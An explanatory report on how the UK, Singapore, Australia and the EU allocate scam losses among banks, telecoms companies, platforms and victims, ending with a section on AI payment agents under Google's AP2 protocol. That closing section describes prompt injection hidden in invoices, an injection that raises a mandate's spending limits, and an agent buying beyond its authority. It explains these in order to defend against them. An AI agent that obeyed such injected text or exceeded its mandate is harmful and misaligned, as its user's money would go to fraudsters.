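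The code divided the loss according to fault, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Authorised Push Payment Scams* (2019) explains. If one firm had broken the code's standards, it paid the whole refund, and if both had, they paid half each. If the victim and both firms were at fault, each bore a third of the loss. If the victim and one firm were at fault, that firm refunded half the victim's money.

When nobody was at fault, the victim still got a refund, and the sending firm could recover the cost from a fund that several large banks had set up. Some banks wanted a levy on Faster Payments to keep the fund going, but Pay.UK, which operates the system, rejected it. One of its reasons, according to *Authorised Push Payment (APP) scams conference call* (Hemsley, 2020), was that a shared fund might weaken each firm's incentive to invest in fraud controls. A bank that contributes a fifth of the fund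 pays only a fifth of the cost of its own claims, plus a fifth of the cost of every other firm's.

### Warnings as a defence

The code defined an effective warning as understandable, clear, impactful, timely and specific to the customer and the risk. Warnings were supposed to make scams less likely to succeed. In practice, a warning that failed to stop a scam could still save the bank money, because the bank could refuse to reimburse the victim on the grounds that she had ignored it.

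An invented example shows how this changes a bank's choices. Suppose one £1,000 payment in 2,000 is a scam, so the average loss is 50p a payment. Software that customers do not notice would catch 30% of the scams and cost 10p a payment. It would save 15p a payment for a bank that refunds every victim, so it is worth buying. Now suppose the bank can add an on-screen warning that stops no scams but lets it refuse half the claims. The warning costs almost nothing and saves the bank 25p a payment. Victims then bear half the losses, so the software would save the bank only 7.5p a payment and is no longer worth buying, even though it would stop as many scams as before.

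The code's definition should have prevented this, since a useless warning didn't meet it. But the bank was the first to judge whether its own warning was effective. A victim who disagreed had to complain to the bank and then to the Ombudsman, and many people don't do that, especially if they have already accepted a partial refund.

The early results suggest that many firms did treat warnings as a defence. The Ombudsman told the PSR in March 2020 that some firms were refusing refunds because they had shown a generic warning, without considering whether it was effective. Some expected customers to have made checks that few people would think of. It said the presumption of a refund was "effectively reversed" in many of the cases it had seen. *Firms told to improve money transfer scam refund process* reported that a separate 2020 review by the Lending Standards Board, which oversaw the code,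 found firms relying heavily on checklists to apportion blame.

Refunds rose, but by less than the PSR had expected. Banks had returned 19% of losses in the first half of 2019, before the code. Members of the code then returned 41% of the losses they assessed under it in the rest of 2019, 38% in the first half of 2020 and 49% in the second half, including money they recovered from fraudsters' accounts. The share ranged from 6% of losses at one bank to 63% at another, according to figures that Hemsley, who ran the PSR, showed to the industry.

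The member banks had broadly similar customers, so low refund rates are more likely to reflect differences in how they applied the exceptions than success at stopping scams. A bank that stopped every scam except those that fool only reckless customers would owe few refunds, but when the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) considered this explanation, it found no close relationship between the banks' scam losses and the share they refunded. It also thought it unlikely that more than half of all victims had been irresponsible. However, the PSR complained that the data were unreliable and that banks often revised them.

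The Lending Standards Board's *Review of Effective Warnings provision of the CRM Code* examined all nine members in late 2020 and found that some payments that should have had a warning had none. Some firms had set arbitrary thresholds, and payments below them got either no warning or only generic text, according to LBC's *Banks need to give more effective money transfer scam warnings, review finds*. In June 2021 the Board's *LSB issues warning to CRM Code signatories* said that members had still not fixed earlier problems and were putting disproportionate responsibility on customers.

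Several banks also complained to the PSR that they had to pay refunds even when customers had clicked past warnings the banks believed to be effective. The code made this argument hard to settle, because any warning that appears in a refund claim has failed to stop that customer. Somebody has to test the warning on other customers to find out whether it works. Finextra's *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings* reported that Which? wanted banks to produce such evidence before they refused to refund anyone for ignoring a warning.

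### Trials of scam warnings

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) reports an online experiment in which consumers saw versions of a mobile banking app with different features intended to stop people from paying fraudsters. Some versions contained traditional warnings, including warnings based on the risk of the payment. Others redesigned the calls to action, the parts of the screen that prompt a user to take the next step. The redesigned prompts greatly reduced the frauds' success rate, while the warnings had much weaker effects.

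This is a problem for the code, which let a bank refuse a refund on the basis of a warning but had no comparable provision on the design of the payment screen. The experiment is better evidence of which method works better than of how many scams either would stop. A real fraudster may stay on the phone throughout, telling the victim which button to press and why the bank's message does not apply to her, which could weaken a redesigned prompt as well as a warning.

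People may also stop noticing warnings they see often, so the Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* suggests showing them on high-risk payments and removing them from low-risk ones. But under the code, a bank that used warnings as a defence would want one on every payment, since it could not know in advance which customer would make a claim.

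Researchers were still studying how well payment warnings work when the code ended. *Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App* describes a planned trial involving the Central Bank of Ireland and Trinity College Dublin. It would compare generic advice, advice about a particular scam and a visual warning, each shown just before the user confirms a payment in a simulated app.

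### Name checking and TSB's guarantee

Confirmation of Payee gives the customer specific information about her payment instead of general advice. She enters the payee's name, sort code and account number, and her bank sends them to the receiving firm, which compares the name with its records. Her app then shows whether the name matches, nearly matches or does not match. She can still pay after a mismatch.

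The check needs both firms to take part, so a bank gains little by adopting it before the others do. In August 2019 the PSR therefore ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce it by 31 March 2020. When the pandemic delayed the work, Hemsley said that the PSR would take no formal action until the end of June against late banks that refunded the customers whom the check would probably have protected. The Lending Standards Board later made the check a condition of the code, according to Finextra's *APP reimbursement code extended to wider range of institutions, CoP mandated*. The PSR also extended its order to about 400 more firms, the last of them by October 2024.

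Name checking made it harder for a fraudster to pose as a builder or solicitor, but Which? had foreseen its limits in 2016. Some fraudsters opened accounts under names very similar to the real payee's, and Which? expected others to switch methods when one stopped working.

In 2019 TSB, a medium-sized bank, promised to refund every customer who fell victim to fraud, including those who had authorised the payment. The Behavioural Insights Team described it as the first British bank to do so. TSB therefore never needed to argue that a warning had been effective, and warnings benefited it only if they stopped scams.

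The guarantee was also a rough test of moral hazard, in this case whether refunds make customers careless. The Payment Systems Regulator's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026) covers the 14 largest banking groups from January to early October 2024. TSB refunded 80% of losses by value, second only to Nationwide's 85%, and its customers had the second-highest loss rate, £278 lost to scams for every £1 million they sent. But the NatWest group refunded 75% and had the second-lowest rate, £86. Banks also differ in their customers and fraud controls, and 14 groups are too few to separate those influences from the effect of a guarantee.

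By 2023 the refund a victim could expect depended heavily on her bank. Code members refunded 68% of losses, while firms outside the code, excluding TSB, refunded 17%. Members had improved a great deal since 2020, but pressure on them could not help the customers of firms that had never joined.

### Philipp v Barclays

One couple asked the courts to recognise a duty that would have applied to every bank. In March 2018 Fiona Philipp sent £700,000, most of the life savings she shared with her husband Robin, to accounts in the United Arab Emirates in two payments. A caller who claimed to work for the Financial Conduct Authority had convinced them that their money was in danger. Barclays telephoned Mrs Philipp before each payment, and she confirmed that she had requested it and wanted to go ahead. A police officer had already warned the couple that they were being defrauded, and they had refused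 to cooperate. When Barclays blocked a third payment, of £250,000, the couple lied to its fraud department to get it released.

Mrs Philipp argued that a bank must not carry out an instruction if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is defrauding the customer. The Court of Appeal accepted that such a duty could exist, but in July 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Leggatt (2023), in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, explained that a bank has a strict duty to follow its customer's instructions. Unless its contract says otherwise, the bank must pay promptly and need not concern itself with the "wisdom or risks" of the customer's decision.

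Mrs Philipp had relied on a line of cases that began with Barclays Bank v Quincecare. In those cases an agent of the customer, such as a company director, gives the payment instruction. If the bank has reasonable grounds to believe that the agent is defrauding the customer, it must make inquiries before it pays. Leggatt held that the bank inquires in order to find out whether the customer really authorised the payment, and nobody doubted that Mrs Philipp had authorised hers. The court left only a narrower claim for trial, that Barclays had been too slow in trying to get the money back.

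After the decision, a bank had no reason in contract law to question a customer's own instruction and some reason not to, since an unjustified delay could put the bank in breach. Leggatt said that whether banks should bear these losses was a matter for regulators, government and Parliament. Parliament had already decided it in section 72 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which became law two weeks before the judgment. Section 72 removed the obstacle in the 2017 Regulations and required the PSR to mandate refunds for scams over Faster Payments.

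### The reimbursement requirement

The reimbursement requirement applies to payments made since 7 October 2024. It covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities, as the voluntary code did. Unlike the code, it binds nearly every firm that offers them accounts that can send or receive Faster Payments. The Bank of England applied matching rules to CHAPS, the system for large same-day payments.

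The sending firm refunds the victim, then collects half of the cost from the receiving firm, and neither has to prove that the other was at fault. This shared liability was the biggest change for receiving firms, which under the code had paid only if they were members and had broken a standard. The Payment Systems Regulator found that in the months before the change, firms outside the 14 largest groups received 19% of consumers' Faster Payments by value but 34% of the money lost to scams. At Prepay Technologies, £3,132 of every £1 million received came from scams, compared with £67 at the NatWest group. The difference may reflect criminals' preference for firms that open accounts quickly online, but a firm that pays half the losses has a reason to find out why criminals choose it.

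Victims normally get their money back within five business days of making a claim. The sending firm can pause this period while it waits for information from the victim, the receiving firm or the police, but it must decide by the 35th business day.

The firm may deduct an excess of up to £100 from each claim, and need not refund more than £85,000. The PSR had planned a cap of £415,000. Firms can waive the excess or pay more than the cap. Victims have 13 months from the last payment to claim.

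Under the consumer standard of caution, customers must still pay attention to specific warnings from their firm or the police, report a scam promptly once they suspect it, answer reasonable requests for information, and agree to have the scam reported to the police. A firm can refuse a refund only if it proves that the customer failed to do one of these through gross negligence. Under the PSR's guidance, a standard message shown on many payments does not count as a specific warning. This removed most of the incentive to show warnings that do not work. To rely on a warning, a firm must now identify the suspicious payment first, and a firm that can do that could often stop the payment.

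The standard and the excess do not apply to a vulnerable customer if the vulnerability affected her ability to protect herself from the scam. Bereavement, illness or poor understanding of money might qualify. The firm has to consider how the customer's circumstances affected her in the particular scam, so someone can be vulnerable to one scam and not to another.

The requirement does not cover international payments, cash, cheques or ordinary disputes over faulty goods. A transfer between two customers of the same bank is also excluded if it does not go through Faster Payments. According to Frontier Economics, the requirement also excludes payments to crypto exchanges and payments between two accounts in the same person's name, unless there is evidence that the victim did not control the second account.

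These last exclusions follow from the definition of a scam payment, which must go to an account that somebody else controls. A victim who buys cryptocurrency for a fake investment often sends pounds to her own account at an exchange first. The theft happens when the cryptocurrency leaves the exchange, and that transfer is not a Faster Payment. The definition therefore gives criminals a reason to have victims move money through their own accounts first.

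### A £20,000 scam under each set of rules

Suppose a caller posing as the bank's fraud team persuades a man to move £20,000 to a "safe account" at another firm. He realises the next morning, a Monday, that it was a scam and makes a claim. His bank has no questions that would pause the deadline, so it should refund him by the following Monday. If the bank deducts the full £100 excess, he gets £19,900, and each firm bears £9,950.

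The table compares this with other versions of the story. It shows what the rules required, though a bank could choose to pay more.

| Rules | Circumstances | Victim gets | Sending firm bears | Receiving firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the code | Victim was careful | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Voluntary code | Only the receiving firm was at fault | £20,000 | £0 | £20,000 |
| Voluntary code | Victim and both firms were at fault | £13,333 | £6,667 | £6,667 |
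| Voluntary code | Only the victim was at fault | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Reimbursement requirement | Ordinary claim, full excess | £19,900 | £9,950 | £9,950 |
| Reimbursement requirement | Victim was vulnerable to the scam | £20,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Reimbursement requirement | Firm proves gross negligence | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Reimbursement requirement | Money went to his own account at a crypto exchange | £0 | £0 | £0 |

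Under the code, both firms could pay less by arguing about fault, and the victim's refund depended on that argument. The reimbursement requirement fixes each firm's share in advance, which saves time but matches the shares to fault less accurately. If the receiving firm had ignored obvious signs that the "safe account" belonged to a criminal, it would still pay only half, and a blameless sending firm would pay the rest.

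### The power to hold a payment

A firm that must refund scam victims needs time to investigate suspicious payments. The 2017 Regulations generally require the money to reach the receiving firm by the end of the business day after the customer's instruction. Under the voluntary code, firms were supposed to delay suspicious payments, and Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner reported that firms worried about the conflict with these time limits. The code's drafters replied that firms should act within the law as it stood, which did not resolve the conflict.

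Mandatory refunds would have made the conflict much more expensive. A firm that could not resolve a suspicion in a day would have had to send the money and risk paying half of the loss, hold it and risk breaking the law, or refuse the payment. Refusal is harsh on a genuine customer buying a car, and a determined victim may try again from another bank.

From 30 October 2024, about three weeks after the refund duty began, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 let sending firms hold suspicious payments for longer, until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the instruction. The firm must have reasonable grounds, by the end of the first business day, to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and must need the extra time to contact the customer or a third party such as the police. It must tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and how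 they can help, unless doing so would be unlawful. The firm is also liable for any charges or interest the customer owes because the payment was late.

The power partly restores the three-day delay that Faster Payments removed, but only for suspicious payments. That should help most with telephone scams, which victims tend to discover quickly.

The legal requirement for reasonable grounds is needed because a firm's own costs would not stop it from delaying many genuine payments. Suppose that holding a £20,000 payment costs the firm £10 in staff time and late charges and uncovers three quarters of scams. If the firm would lose £9,950 to a scam, it would gain by holding any payment with more than about a 0.13% chance of being one. At that threshold, it would delay roughly 750 genuine payments for every scam, and the £10 does not account for customers' anxiety or a lost house purchase.

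### Objections to mandatory refunds

The oldest objection to refunds was moral hazard, the risk that customers would take less care. Writing about the voluntary code, Foot Anstey said the industry and the police had long regarded refunds "come what may" as self-defeating. The PSR had a legal duty to consider the principle that people who use payment services should take responsibility for their decisions, and it responded with the excess and the standard of caution. Neither gives customers a strong incentive to be careful with a £20,000 payment, because the excess is 0.5% of the loss and gross negligence is hard to prove. Even so, Frontier Economics later found no evidence that changes in customers' behaviour had affected the level of reported fraud.

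Critics also predicted false claims, in which one person sends £20,000 to an accomplice, reports a scam and receives a £19,900 refund. The accomplice keeps the original payment, so together they nearly double their money. The low cost of false claims at American cash machines is only partly reassuring, because cash machines have low withdrawal limits and a scam refund can reach £85,000. However, a transfer has a named account holder at each end, and the claimant has to agree to a police report.

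Smaller payment firms and their trade bodies worried that the firms might not survive. A large bank can spread an unusual loss over millions of customers, but a new firm with little capital might not withstand a few large claims, particularly for scams that began elsewhere but sent money to its accounts. Under the original cap of £415,000, its half of a single refund could have reached £207,500. Critics expected some firms to close or to turn away customers who looked risky, which would leave the big banks with less competition.

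In September 2024, a few weeks before the rules began, the PSR agreed to lower the cap from £415,000 to £85,000. It had reviewed more than 250,000 scam cases from 2023 and found 411 above £85,000, of which 18 were above £415,000. The change reduced the most a receiving firm could be required to pay on one claim to £42,500. It did not limit the number of claims, which mattered more to the firms that received the most scam payments.

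## Scam liability rules in Singapore, Australia and the European Union, 2024 to 2026

Britain's reimbursement requirement refunds most scam victims whatever their bank did to protect them. Singapore and Australia use duty-based liability, so a company pays only if it breached a duty. The EU has agreed on a mixture, with full refunds for some kinds of fraud and duty-based liability for the rest. The British rule applies only to payment firms, but the other three also impose duties on telecoms companies, and Australia and the EU include online platforms too. Of the three, only Singapore's scheme was fully in force in late 2026, so there is much less evidence on their results than on Britain's.

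### Singapore's order of loss

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework is a response to phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a trusted organisation to obtain passwords or codes. About 800 customers of OCBC, a large bank, lost S$13.7 million to scammers, an average of about S$17,000 each, according to Mothership's *S'pore banks & telcos may have to share losses of scams* (2023). In February 2022, the authorities announced a framework for sharing such losses. In October 2023, the central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), and the telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published detailed proposals. The framework took effect on 16 December 2024.

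The framework assigns each loss in a fixed order. If the customer's bank breached one of its duties, the bank bears the full loss. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms company breached one, the telecoms company bears the full loss. If both met their duties, the customer bears the full loss.

According to The Asian Banker, banks are first in line to bear losses because they control whether money leaves an account, while telecoms companies only carry the text messages that banks send to customers. A careless telecoms company therefore pays nothing when the bank was careless too. If banks were in breach in a fifth of cases, a telecoms company would pay for its own failures in only the other four fifths.

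Singapore's framework places duties on the firms that issued the victim's account and on mobile network operators, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Shared Responsibility Framework for FIs, Telcos, and consumers for phishing scams* (2024). It assigns none of the loss to the firm that holds the fraudster's account, although that firm may be best able to spot the fraudster. In Britain, that firm pays half of the refund for an authorised push payment (APP) scam.

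The scope is also narrow. IMDA (2023) limited the proposals to unauthorised payments resulting from phishing, and Deloitte notes that scams using malicious software are excluded. Someone who sends a deposit for a holiday flat that does not exist gets nothing under the framework, because she authorised the payment.

### Waiting periods and alerts

Singapore's guidelines specify some of the delays and checks that British rules leave to each bank. When someone activates a digital security token, the feature of a banking app that approves payments, the bank must block its use for high-risk changes, such as adding a payee or raising a payment limit, for 12 hours. The bank must also send an immediate alert about the activation, any high-risk change and each outgoing payment. It must run a 24-hour reporting line and give customers a way to block their own accounts.

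These duties work together. Suppose a fraudster obtains a woman's password and one-time code at 11 p.m. and activates a token on his own phone. She gets an alert at once, and he cannot add his account as a payee until 11 a.m. If she sees the alert at breakfast, she can block her account before any money leaves. The waiting period rarely inconveniences honest customers, because it applies only when they set up a new phone.

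If the customer never sees the alert, the bank has still done its duty and she bears the loss. An alert can therefore protect the bank, as the warnings under Britain's voluntary code did. It is at least more useful than a generic warning, because it is about something that has just happened to her account.

Reed Smith reports that MAS and IMDA added a duty for banks to watch for fraud after the consultation. Under the guidelines, when someone is rapidly draining a large sum from an account, the bank must either block the payments until the customer confirms them, or notify the customer and hold the payments for at least 24 hours. Banks had six months from the start of the framework to comply.

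Telecoms companies have three duties, all concerning text messages. They must accept messages that display an organisation's name only from authorised intermediaries, block such messages from anyone else, and filter out messages containing known phishing links. The duties do not cover scams carried out through phone calls or social network advertisements.

### Australia's penalties and compensation

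Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers far more kinds of scam, including those in which the victim sends the money. Scam losses in 2024 were at least A$2.03 billion, from 494,732 reports, according to figures cited by the national audit office, ANAO. Parliament passed the framework in February 2025. ANAO expected companies' obligations to start by mid-2026, but Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that most will now start on 31 March 2027.

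The Australian Government has designated banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms such as social networks. Its *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework) Rules 2026* (2026), registered on 31 August, mainly set out which companies are not designated, and define tests for revenue and active Australian users.

Designated companies must follow six principles, which cover governance, prevention, detection, disruption, response and reporting. According to Financier Worldwide's *Australia's world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*, three of these require a company to take "reasonable steps", and a code for each sector gives more specific steps. A company that breaches any principle can face a large civil penalty.

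A court can order the penalties, at the regulator's request, for a missing precaution even if nobody lost money, which makes them similar to the fines that Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa recommended. A social network therefore cannot rely on the banks to catch the scams that it lets through. The penalties do not compensate victims, who must complain to the companies involved and, if that fails, to an external dispute scheme. Companies have had to join such a scheme since 1 September 2026. The government chose the Australian Financial Complaints Authority for this role, but the legal instrument appointing it was still missing in June, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

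A victim may have trouble showing which of three companies failed to take reasonable steps, because she doesn't know what the bank's software flagged or how many people had reported the advertisement. For small losses, an investigation could cost more than the sum in dispute. The Australian government has proposed automatic compensation for losses under A$3,000, which would avoid that expense. If the proposal goes ahead, Australia will have something close to the British approach for small losses and duty-based liability for larger ones.

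The duties may also cause friction that payment data does not record. The Digital Economy Council of Australia argues in its *DECA SPF Submission* (2026) that the draft banking rules would entrench "debanking", the practice of closing or refusing accounts for whole categories of customer. The council has an interest in the matter because it represents digital asset businesses, which banks often regard as risky. Still, refusing an account is an easy way for a bank to show that it took steps against scams, and the harm falls on the rejected customer.

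### Refunds and duties in the EU regulation

The EU's new payment services regulation is close to becoming law. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The European Parliament still has to vote, and the chair of its economic committee has said she would recommend accepting the text unchanged. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, which means late 2028 even if it is published in January 2027.

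The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the final compromise text, keeps the full refund for unauthorised payments and adds one for APP scams in which a fraudster poses as the consumer's own payment firm, using channels such as its telephone number or website, and persuades her to send money. The consumer must promptly report the scam to both the firm and the police. The firm has 15 business days to pay or refuse, and can refuse only for fraud or gross negligence, which it must prove.

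This right does not cover scams in which the caller poses as a police officer or a tax official. The drafters rejected refunds for every fraud as too costly for payment firms and warned of "moral hazard and a reduction in the customer's vigilance". In Britain, the PSR and Frontier Economics found little sign of that effect, but they published their evaluations in 2026, after the drafters had settled the text.

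Other victims may recover their money if a firm failed in a duty. A sending firm that has objective reasons to suspect fraud must suspend the payment, and if it doesn't, the payer bears none of the loss unless she acted fraudulently. The receiving firm must return money when the signs of fraud are "clear and incontrovertible". If a payment goes wrong because a firm didn't properly check the payee's name against the account, the sending firm refunds the payer and can recover the money from the receiving firm if that firm was at fault.

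Both firms must also monitor each payment for fraud before the money becomes available to the payee. The sending firm must refund the payer if it cannot give her evidence that both did so. This duty is easy to verify because a computer can record every check, but the record shows only that software examined the payment. The text lists some risk factors the software must consider, such as known fraud scenarios, but does not set a proportion of frauds that it must catch. Courts may have to decide whether very poor monitoring counts as monitoring.

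Like Singapore, the EU prescribes some delays. If a customer remotely activates a banking app or raises her spending limit, the change takes effect only after four hours. She can shorten the delay or opt out of it, but that choice also has to wait out the existing delay, so a fraudster cannot persuade her to remove it immediately. Once an opt-out takes effect, she no longer has this protection.

An instant transfer in euros must arrive within ten seconds. That is too short for a telephone call, so the text drops the sending firm's duty to contact the payer. The firm has to pay or refuse using the information it already has. British firms can hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days while they ask questions. European firms will probably refuse more genuine instant payments, miss more frauds, or both. To limit refusals, the text provides that neither an unusual payment nor a failed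 name check is enough reason to refuse on its own.

### When platforms have to pay

Online platforms that knew of fraudulent content and failed to remove it will have to reimburse payment firms that have refunded customers, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. Payment firms must report such content when they learn that it led to a fraud. They also have a financial reason to report it quickly, because a report can make the platform liable for later losses.

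Suppose a fake bank page on a hosting service leads to €10,000 of fraud a day for ten days. A bank reports the page at the end of the third day, and the host ignores the report. Payment firms bear the first €30,000 and can try to recover most of the remaining €70,000 from the host. The rule gives the host a reason to respond to reports, but little reason to look for fraud that nobody has reported.

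For the platform to be liable, the payment firm must also have been required to refund the victim for an unauthorised payment or for impersonation of the firm. Someone who sends money to a fake investment she saw advertised has neither kind of claim, so the platform owes her bank nothing under this rule, even if it ignored reports about the advertisement. For fake investments, the EU relies on a separate duty for the largest platforms and search engines. They must ask anyone advertising regulated financial services for proof of authorisation, make their best efforts to check it, and refuse the advertisement if they receive none.

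Finextra reported that CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, said the agreement "sides with Big Banks and Telcos". The complaint about telecoms companies has some basis, because the clause that makes platforms repay refunds does not cover them. They must still take measures against faked caller numbers and set up or join a channel for exchanging information with payment firms.

British platforms and telecoms companies contribute nothing to refunds under the reimbursement requirement. The PSR planned to publish data in December 2026 on the platforms and services that scammers commonly use, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Payments View* (2026). Bad publicity may push platforms to improve their checks, but it is a much weaker incentive than having to contribute to refunds.

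### One phishing loss under four sets of rules

A woman receives a text message that appears to come from her bank. It leads her to a fake website, where she enters her password and a one-time code, and the fraudster uses them to take 20,000 in the local currency. She has not been grossly negligent. The table shows who bears the loss, and how that changes if the fraudster instead phones her, posing as her bank, and persuades her to send the money herself.

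| Rules | Fraudster takes the money | She sends it to the false bank caller | Checks the rules reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Sending firm, apart from any small excess | Sending and receiving firms, half each, apart from any excess | Any check that prevents a loss |
| Singapore | Bank if in breach, otherwise telecoms company if in breach, otherwise the woman | The woman | Waiting periods, alerts, fraud surveillance and message filters |
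| Australia, from March 2027 | Companies that breached their duties, otherwise the woman | The same | Reasonable steps by banks, telecoms companies and platforms |
| EU, from about late 2028 | Sending firm, with possible recovery from others at fault | The same | Secure communication channels, authentication and monitoring |

The table covers only the schemes. A victim in Singapore or Australia may have another claim under older rules or receive a voluntary payment from their bank. The first column shows that Britain and the EU treat ordinary phishing as theft and make the bank refund the loss, while Singapore's framework can leave the same loss with the customer.

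### Arguments over duty-based liability

Supporters of duty-based liability can point out that companies know in advance what they have to do. Ho Hern Shin of MAS said that payouts for breaches would encourage "vigilance by all parties", according to Fintech News Singapore's *FIs and Telcos May Have to Bear Full Loss for Phishing Scams*. An investigator can check records to see whether a bank sent an alert or a telecoms company filtered a message, which is much easier than deciding whether a customer should have been suspicious.

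Duties are also a fair way to make companies that never handle the money help prevent scams. A telecoms company carries billions of harmless messages, and if it had to pay for every scam that used its network, it would pay for many losses it could not have prevented. A duty to block known phishing links requires only what the company is able to do.

Duties can also limit the checks and delays that customers face. A bank that is liable for all losses may check too much, but a bank that is not liable once it has met its duties has no reason to add telephone interviews and further delays. If the regulator has chosen the duties well, customers face about the right amount of checking and delay.

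This approach depends on the regulator listing the right checks. Suppose, with invented figures, that phishing would cost a Singaporean bank's customers S$1 million a month if the bank did nothing. The listed checks cost S$100,000 and prevent S$400,000 of losses. New software that is not on the list would cost S$50,000 and prevent another S$200,000. The bank would buy the software if it had to refund every victim. But if it pays only for breaches, running the listed checks already frees it from liability, so it would not buy the software and its customers would go on losing S$600,000 a month.

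The same bank would run the listed checks even if they prevented nothing, because omitting them could expose it to S$1 million of claims. Duty-based liability therefore gives companies a strong reason to run the listed checks, whether or not they work. Fraudsters can also read the list and switch to methods it does not cover.

Regulators can reduce this problem by updating the list of duties, as Singapore did when it added fraud surveillance, or by using a broader standard, such as Australia's requirement to take reasonable steps. A broader standard gives companies some reason to keep improving, but it provides less of the certainty that made duties attractive and makes victims' claims harder to prove.

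There appear to be no published figures on how often banks or telecoms companies in Singapore have paid under the framework, or how much of the losses customers have had to bear. Such figures could show how serious the problem is. National totals for scam losses are not a substitute, because they include many scams outside the framework. The EU text would require payment firms to report how many refunds they refused and why, which would make it possible to compare the losses left with victims across 27 countries.

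## AI agents enter the payment chain, 2025 to 2026

Most of the checks described so far need a person to read a warning, answer the bank's telephone call or notice an alert. When an AI agent pays for that person, the warning may go to the agent, and the person may be away when the money leaves. The agent also adds a new company to the payment chain, the agent provider, which supplies the agent to the person or firm using it. During 2025 and 2026, technology companies and card networks published several schemes to replace the checks that don't work when the buyer is away.

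### Buying a pair of shoes

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for payments by AI agents. A woman might, for example, tell an agent to buy a certain pair of running shoes when the price drops below £100. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives almost the same example. AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. Only the holder of a secret key can make the signature, but other companies can check it.

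The table compares her own purchase with the agent's.

| Step | What she would check herself | What replaces her check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the shoes | Size, description and reviews | A list of acceptable items in the mandate, otherwise the agent's judgement |
| Choosing the shop | Whether the website looks genuine | A list of allowed merchants if she sets one, otherwise the agent's judgement |
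| Agreeing the price | The total on the checkout page | A spending limit in the mandate |
| Proving consent | Approval on her phone when she pays | Her earlier approval of the mandate, plus the agent's own signature |
| Handing over card details | Whether to trust the shop with her card number | A payment token that works only for this order |
| Delivery | Whether the right shoes arrive | Nothing, so she still has to look in the box |

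A list of allowed merchants in the mandate would keep the agent away from a fake shop. But a buyer may be using an agent because she doesn't know which shop will have the lowest price. If she leaves the list out, nothing in the mandate replaces the check she would make by looking at the website herself.

Even a simple spending limit can block a purchase that the user would have approved. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) summarises a June event where participants discussed an agent that finds a product for £202 when its user has set a maximum of £200. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the company that holds the user's card details must refuse to release them for that purchase, although many people would happily pay the extra £2.

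### Paying an invoice

Suppose a building firm lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, and an invoice arrives from a timber merchant. Before paying, the agent can compare the invoice with the firm's order, as a careful clerk would, if the firm keeps its orders where the agent can read them. Otherwise, the agent has only the invoice, which comes from the party asking for payment. The invoice could also contain a prompt injection, which is hidden text written to make an AI agent follow someone else's instructions.

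The clerk would then ask the site manager whether the timber had arrived. A mandate includes no equivalent check, and the agent can confirm delivery only if the manager records it somewhere.

If the invoice gave new bank details, the clerk would phone the merchant on a number already in the files. That call would have saved the couple who paid £25,000 to a fraudster using their builder's invoice. An AP2 mandate can restrict payments to a list of payees, but AP2's standard merchant record contains an identifier, a name and sometimes a website, with no field for a bank account. AP2 began with card payments, and bank transfers are on its roadmap. For transfers, a list of names would not replace the clerk's call, because the fraudster keeps the supplier's name and changes the account.

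The firm's bank would still compare the payee's name with the name on the account. But the result may now go to software, so somebody has to decide in advance whether a near match stops the payment. If suppliers charge for late payment, the firm has a reason to let near matches through.

Finally, the owner might have approved every payment. A mandate can replace her approval with a maximum for each payment, a total budget and a limit on how often the agent pays. These limits reduce the loss from fraud but don't detect it. If the timber merchant usually bills about £800 a month and the owner allows £1,000, a fraudster who has changed the bank details can take £1,000 a month until the real merchant complains.

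### How an AP2 mandate works

If the user is present, she approves the final order and payment, much as she would on a shop's website. If she is away, a purchase under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* goes roughly as follows.

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one for the order and one for the payment. They contain limits, such as acceptable items and a maximum price, because there is no finished order yet.
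2. A trusted surface, which is a screen that no AI model controls, shows her the limits. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the mandates receive a signature.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the resulting order.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that order. The open mandates include the agent's public key, so a different agent can't use them.
5. The credential provider, for example a digital wallet that holds her card, compares the payment with her limits and releases a payment token.
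6. The merchant compares the order with her limits, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to the order. Both send back signed receipts.

The comparisons must run in ordinary code that follows fixed rules, because AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 therefore puts its main checks outside the agent. A misled agent can still make a bad purchase, but only within the limits.

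Requiring a payment mandate works well against an agent that exceeds its authority. If a user asks an agent to research laptops and the agent tries to buy one, it has no payment mandate, so the credential provider should not release a token.

It works much less well against a dishonest seller. The merchant's signature proves that the merchant made the offer and that nobody changed it afterwards, but a fraudulent shop can sign its offers too.

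One weakness in the design is that the agent drafts the mandate, so a prompt injection that arrives early enough could raise the limits before the user sees them. If the user asks for £100 and the agent writes £1,000, the only remaining check is whether the user reads the screen.

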